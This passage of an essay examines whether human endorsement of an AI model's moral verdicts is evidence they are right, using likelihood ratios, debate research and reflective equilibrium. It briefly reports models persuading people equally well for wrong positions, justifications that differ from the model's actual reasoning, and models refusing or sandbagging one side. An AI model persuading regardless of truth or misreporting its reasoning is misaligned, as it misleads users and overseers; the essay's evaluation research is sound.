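A rejection would have changed her view even less. People reject 60 of the right verdicts and 70 of the wrong ones, so 46% of the verdicts they reject are right.

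For other starting points, the rule is:

odds after Ben accepts = odds before × likelihood ratio

An evaluator who already thought the verdict 80% likely to be right (odds of 4 to 1) would raise that to 84% (odds of 5.3 to 1).

The table applies the same arithmetic to four invented groups of judges, starting from even odds each time.

| Invented judges | Accept right verdicts | Accept wrong verdicts | Ratio | Chance the verdict is right if they accept | Chance it is right if they reject |
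|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat discerning | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 57% | 46% |
| Very resistant | 4% | 1% | 4 | 80% | 49% |
| Easily persuaded | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% | 33% |
| Persuaded equally by either side | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Resistance makes judges reject right verdicts. The very resistant judges reject 96 of every 100, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from their refusals, but she learns more from their rare acceptances than from anyone else's. Malleability makes judges accept wrong verdicts. The easily persuaded judges accept 80 of every 100, so she learns little when they agree and rather more when they refuse. She learns nothing from the judges in the last row, because the model persuades them just as well when it is wrong as when it is right.

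Asking more people helps less when their judgments are not independent. If ten people from the first row decided independently and all accepted, the ratios would multiply to about 18, and the evaluator could be 95% sure. But ten people who hear the same argument and grew up in the same society are not independent, because if Ben can't see the mistake in an argument, his neighbours may well miss it too.

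Real people may be close to the last row. In experiments where researchers told GPT-4o which side to argue, it shifted people's judgments of dilemmas towards whichever side it was given, and it argued for conspiracy theories about as effectively as against them. A model defending its own verdict, however, might make a better case when the verdict is right, which would raise the ratio.

### A hard audience can make a good argument look bad

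The share of people who accept a verdict also depends on how many were already strongly committed to the opposite view. Suppose an argument persuades 10% of those people and 50% of everyone else. On one topic, 60 people in a sample of 100 are strongly committed. The argument persuades 6 of them and 20 of the other 40, or 26% of the sample. On another topic, only 15 in 100 are strongly committed. An equally good argument persuades, on average, 1.5 of them and 42.5 of the other 85, or 44% of the sample.

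Committed people responded the same way on both topics, everyone else also responded consistently across the two, and the argument on the first topic was no worse than the argument on the second. An evaluator who saw only the totals would still conclude that the model reasons much better about the second topic.

The effect can even make acceptance count against a verdict. Euthanasia might be a topic of the first kind, and selling a laptop to an uncle one of the second. If the model were right about euthanasia and wrong about the laptop, people would accept the wrong verdict more often than the right one, and the likelihood ratio for this pair would be 26 ÷ 44, or 0.59.

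Dropouts can also distort the overall acceptance rate. If half of the 60 committed people lose patience and leave, 70 people remain, of whom 23 accept the verdict. The rate rises from 26% to 33% because committed people have left. This is a realistic worry, since Crabtree and colleagues lost far more people from their chatbot group than from their control group.

### Why nobody can count the errors

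On factual questions, an evaluator can measure the likelihood ratio directly. She can choose questions whose answers she knows, have a model argue for right and wrong answers, and count how often people accept each. Researchers have done something similar with *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* points out, those studies used tasks such as reading comprehension, mathematics and coding, where the researchers could give one debater an answer they knew to be wrong.

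Nobody has an answer key for euthanasia, so the evaluator could instead test moral questions on which almost everyone agrees. For example, she could count how many people a model talks into doubting that it is wrong to torture a baby for fun. The result would be worth knowing, but people who stand firm on that question might still accept a wrong verdict about euthanasia, where they have no such certainty. An answer key based on general agreement would also contain any mistake that nearly everyone shares, as a benchmark of majority opinion from 1850 would.

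Experts might be a better standard than the public, and some researchers already grade a model's moral reasoning against the work of ethicists. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* objects that this still treats one set of human views as the truth, which is a problem in societies where people hold many different values.

Expert answers can also be incomplete. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines MoReBench, a set of 1,000 cases with rubrics (scoring guides) that human experts wrote to grade moral reasoning. Leading models had scored poorly against these rubrics. When the researchers asked models to write the rubrics themselves, the models' rubrics matched the experts' better than their ordinary answers had. The researchers argue that the remaining differences may largely reflect how many considerations bear on most moral problems. If so, a model can lose marks for raising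 a good point that the experts left out.

It is also unclear who should choose the experts. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, argues that we typically have no comparable check on moral expertise. We usually have to make our own moral judgments and compare them with the other person's. We therefore tend to credit people with unusually good moral judgment when they agree with us on most issues, and to doubt those who often disagree. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that even what makes someone a moral expert depends on moral theory, so a utilitarian and a defender of absolute duties might choose different people.

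Ben has the same problem with the model. If its moral judgment is better than his, the evidence will be its disagreements with him on questions he has got wrong, but those same disagreements will make him doubt its judgment.

One possible independent check is what happens to people who follow the advice. If a model's users keep repairing their friendships and family relationships, that is some evidence that it advises them well. But this check works better for a family quarrel than for euthanasia, and a person's life can improve in ways that harm someone else.

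McGrath's working hypothesis is that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary knowledge of the world, as Phillips (2020) explains in *Moral Knowledge*, a review of her book. They can improve their judgment by comparing it with other people's, and experience can count for or against a moral view. In one of McGrath's examples, a woman thinks a practice is seriously wrong, then learns that a neighbour she considers a good person does it. It may be reasonable for her to become less sure that the practice is wrong.

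This kind of evidence can mislead, however, when decent people commonly do something that is in fact seriously wrong, because their example makes it look acceptable. McGrath notes that this creates difficulties for moral reformers. For the same reason, even people who weigh their evidence sensibly could reject a model's moral verdict that is correct but unfamiliar.

### Agreeing with the argument or with the machine

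Ben might also accept a verdict simply because the model gave it. Philosophers call this *deference*, and Landes and colleagues contrast it with changing one's mind after weighing the reasons. If Ben defers, he will accept a wrong verdict as readily as a right one, and his agreement gives the evaluator no information beyond the model's own answer.

In experiments by Landes and colleagues, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice without reasons, which suggests deference, but absurd reasons made advice less persuasive. The researchers suspect that people use a rough rule, accepting advice if it "seems good enough". They also found that people can be persuaded by arguments they consider weak. Participants in the first experiment rated the quality of selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average and altruistic advice at 79, yet selfish advice was more persuasive in the second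 experiment.

Deferring to someone else's judgment seems stranger on moral questions than on other subjects. McGrath presented this puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), and *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates it with two cases. Luc believes that the city of Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, and nobody finds this odd. John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he considers a moral expert, told him so. This seems odd even to many people who think there are moral facts for Stephanie to know.

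McGrath's explanation is that we want people to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and John doesn't know those reasons. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that in the cases that seem odd, John and Stephanie know the same relevant facts and think equally clearly, so he has no good reason to replace his judgment entirely with hers.

An evaluator can test for deference by asking Ben to explain the verdict in his own words, answer the objection he used to find convincing, and judge a new case. If he can do none of these, his agreement deserves little weight. But a good explanation would not prove that the argument convinced him. Hall and colleagues' participants gave coherent reasons for moral positions they had rejected minutes earlier.

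Even if Ben follows the argument perfectly, the model may have reached its verdict through different reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability* had nine models judge 200 ambiguous dilemmas. For the eight models whose reasoning was available at least in summary, it compared the type of argument in the reasoning before the verdict with the type in the justification afterwards. The two differed on at least 20% of dilemmas for each of these models. Ben may therefore endorse an argument that had little to do with the verdict, in which case his agreement is weak evidence about how the model will judge the next case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the broader point that good answers in moral scenarios do not show that a model has moral understanding.

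### The best defence of the test

Every alternative to the endorsement test also relies on human judgment. Expert rubrics record the judgments of experts. *Measuring AI Accountability* proposes scoring how well a model defends its verdict against critical questions, whatever the verdict. But people still had to decide what counts as a good defence. A utilitarian and a deontological answer can also both score highly, so evaluators cannot use the method to choose between opposite verdicts on euthanasia. If evaluators have to rely on human judgment, it makes sense to consult people after they have heard the relevant arguments.

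This defence rests on reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed for moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person begins with *considered judgments*, made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would explain those judgments and, where the two conflict, revises either one until they agree. Even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points" and remain open to revision.

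The philosopher Thomas Scanlon has called this the only defensible method. On this view, an argument or theory counts only if the person reflecting is persuaded by it. It would therefore make no sense to dismiss Ben's reflective agreement as mere opinion, because there is no better standard to judge it by.

But a short conversation with a chatbot is far less thorough than the search for reflective equilibrium. Rawls wanted people to consider a wide range of principles and the arguments for them, whereas the endorsement test gives Ben one side of the case, written by the model under evaluation. Even the full method does not guarantee a good result. McGrath argues that it is as compatible with bad moral reasoning as with good, because someone can start from terrible convictions and make them fit together. Scanlon himself denies that a conscientious search for equilibrium always justifies the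 principles a person reaches.

The order in which people consider cases can also affect their conclusions. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found such effects among professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people can learn about these biases and correct for them as they reflect.

The defence does help clarify what the test should measure. Readers who doubt that moral facts exist independently of us can take a right verdict to be one that people would accept after much fuller reflection. A false endorsement is then a verdict that Ben accepts today but would reject after hearing the other side and thinking for longer. An evaluator can partly check for this by presenting the other side to Ben and giving him more time to think.

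Even after seeing whether a participant accepts an argument, a researcher can't observe where unlimited reflection would lead him. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even at reflective equilibrium, so some questions may have no answer that everyone would eventually endorse.

### Is it unreasonable to hold firm?

Suppose Ben listens carefully, cannot find a flaw in the argument, and says he still thinks doctors must not kill. He may be biased, but he may also have good reasons for not changing his mind.

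Someone who can't answer a model's argument about euthanasia could point out that the model would probably have had an impressive argument for the other side too. What matters for him is whether he is more likely to hear an argument he can't answer if euthanasia is permissible than if it isn't. AI systems have already out-persuaded champion debaters. If one of them could produce a convincing argument either way, hearing such an argument should hardly change his mind.

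McGrath also argues that someone can know a moral truth without being able to give the reasons for it, because people absorb much of their moral knowledge from those around them. If she is right, Ben's failure to answer a chatbot on the spot doesn't show that he lacks knowledge. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* tentatively suggests that deferring seems more suspect the closer a subject is to a person's sense of identity, and Ben's opposition to euthanasia may be very close to his own sense of identity.

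Dismissing an argument because the speaker is skilled would protect any conviction, however bad. A man who opposed votes for women could have dismissed the suffragists this way. Someone who distrusts every good arguer will miss the arguments most likely to correct his mistakes. His caution also looks less principled if he applies it only to his opponents. Velez and Liu's participants were much more ready to dismiss arguments against their position than arguments for it.

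There are also reasonable responses between holding firm and giving in. Philosophers disagree about how people should respond when they learn that an *epistemic peer*, someone equally well informed and careful, disagrees with them. Some think it can be rational to hold firm, while others think both people should become less sure. One proposal is to split the difference, so that if Ben is 95% sure that euthanasia is wrong and a model he regards as a peer puts the chance at 25%, he should move to 60%.

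Ben would then have moved 35 points towards the model's view but would still say euthanasia is wrong. An evaluator who counted only changes of verdict would record a rejection. Recording his confidence as well would show that the argument had affected him a great deal.

An evaluator can't tell from a single rejection whether Ben is cautious or biased. It would help to know how he responds to several arguments, including weak ones for his own side. If he is equally wary of clever arguments from both sides, and sound arguments move him more than flawed ones, his resistance is probably reasonable. If he rejects every opposing argument regardless of its quality, his rejection isn't evidence that an argument is flawed, even if he happens to be right.

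### A better version of the test

Evaluators can reduce several of these problems even without an answer key. The most useful change would be to have the model argue both for and against its verdict. The evaluator would randomly assign each person to hear one side and tell the model to try equally hard on both. This reduces the risk of false endorsement because it shows how much of the model's success comes from persuasive skill.

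Suppose a model argues both sides of 100 moral questions, and on each one it persuades 40% of people when it argues one side and 30% when it argues the other. If the more persuasive side is always right, the likelihood ratio, which is the acceptance rate for right verdicts divided by the rate for wrong ones, is 1.33. If the more persuasive side is always wrong, the ratio is 0.75, and acceptance is evidence against a verdict. An evaluator without an answer key can't tell which of these is the case. But if the model persuades 35% of people whichever side it argues, on every question, the ratio is 1 no matter which side is right. Testing both sides can therefore show that acceptance is worthless as evidence, but an answer key is needed to show that it has any value.

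It is also hard to guarantee that a model will argue equally hard for both sides. GPT-5.2 often refused to argue for conspiracy theories, and a model might also argue half-heartedly for moral views that its developers trained it to avoid. *Measuring AI Accountability* cites research in which AI debaters were less persuasive when they had to defend an incorrect position. That may mean the truth is easier to defend, but on a moral question an evaluator could not rule out that one side was less persuasive only because the developers disliked it.

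She should also include a control group that talks with the model about something else. This reduces false endorsements from random drift, but it does not show whether the argument persuaded anyone for good reasons.

An evaluator who measures moral conviction before the conversation and reports results at each level is less likely to mistake a hard-to-persuade audience for a bad argument. In the earlier example, she would see acceptance rates of 10% and 50% on both topics, instead of misleading totals of 26% and 44%. She should ask about conviction several days earlier, among unrelated questions, because Luttrell and colleagues' experiments suggest that leading people to see an attitude as moral makes them harder to persuade. She will then know where rejections are concentrated, but not whether they are mistakes, since committed people may still reject correct verdicts.

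Asking separately about facts and values can reduce both kinds of error. The evaluator could ask Ben, before and after the argument, how often doctors pressure disabled patients, and whether euthanasia would be wrong even if nobody were under pressure. If he accepted the verdict because the model gave him a false statistic, she can check the statistic and disregard his acceptance. If he rejected it because of his own factual mistake, she need not blame the model's moral reasoning. But no statistic can settle the question about values, and Ben may not know which belief changed his mind.

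The evaluator should ask again some weeks later, and once more after Ben has heard the opposing case. Waiting can expose a false endorsement that rested on a passing impression, and it can correct a missed endorsement if Ben is persuaded after thinking it over. Because the order of arguments can affect people's answers, she should randomize which side they hear first.

But a lasting change in someone's moral views can still be a mistake. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for judging actions by rules with one group and by outcomes with another. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.73 in utilitarian inclination. An evaluator cannot tell from these lasting changes in opposite directions which group's judgment improved. More argument may not help every judge, either. Irving and Askell suggest that debate could correct the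 mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and reinforce the mistakes of those below it, though they present this only as an intuition.

Finally, the evaluator can test the same judges on factual questions with known answers, with the same model arguing for both right and wrong answers. If the judges accept 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, their likelihood ratio is 2. She could then give less weight to the moral verdicts of judges who accept almost anything or reject almost everything. This would reduce both kinds of error if people who judge factual arguments well also judge moral ones well.

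That may not be true. Someone arguing for a false factual claim often has to invent or omit evidence, and a careful judge can check the evidence. An argument for a wrong moral verdict need not contain any false statements. People also tend to care less about a reading-comprehension question than Ben does about euthanasia. The evaluator could narrow that gap by choosing factual questions that people care about, such as whether fraud decided an election, but Ben still couldn't look up whether it is morally acceptable for a doctor to end a patient's life.
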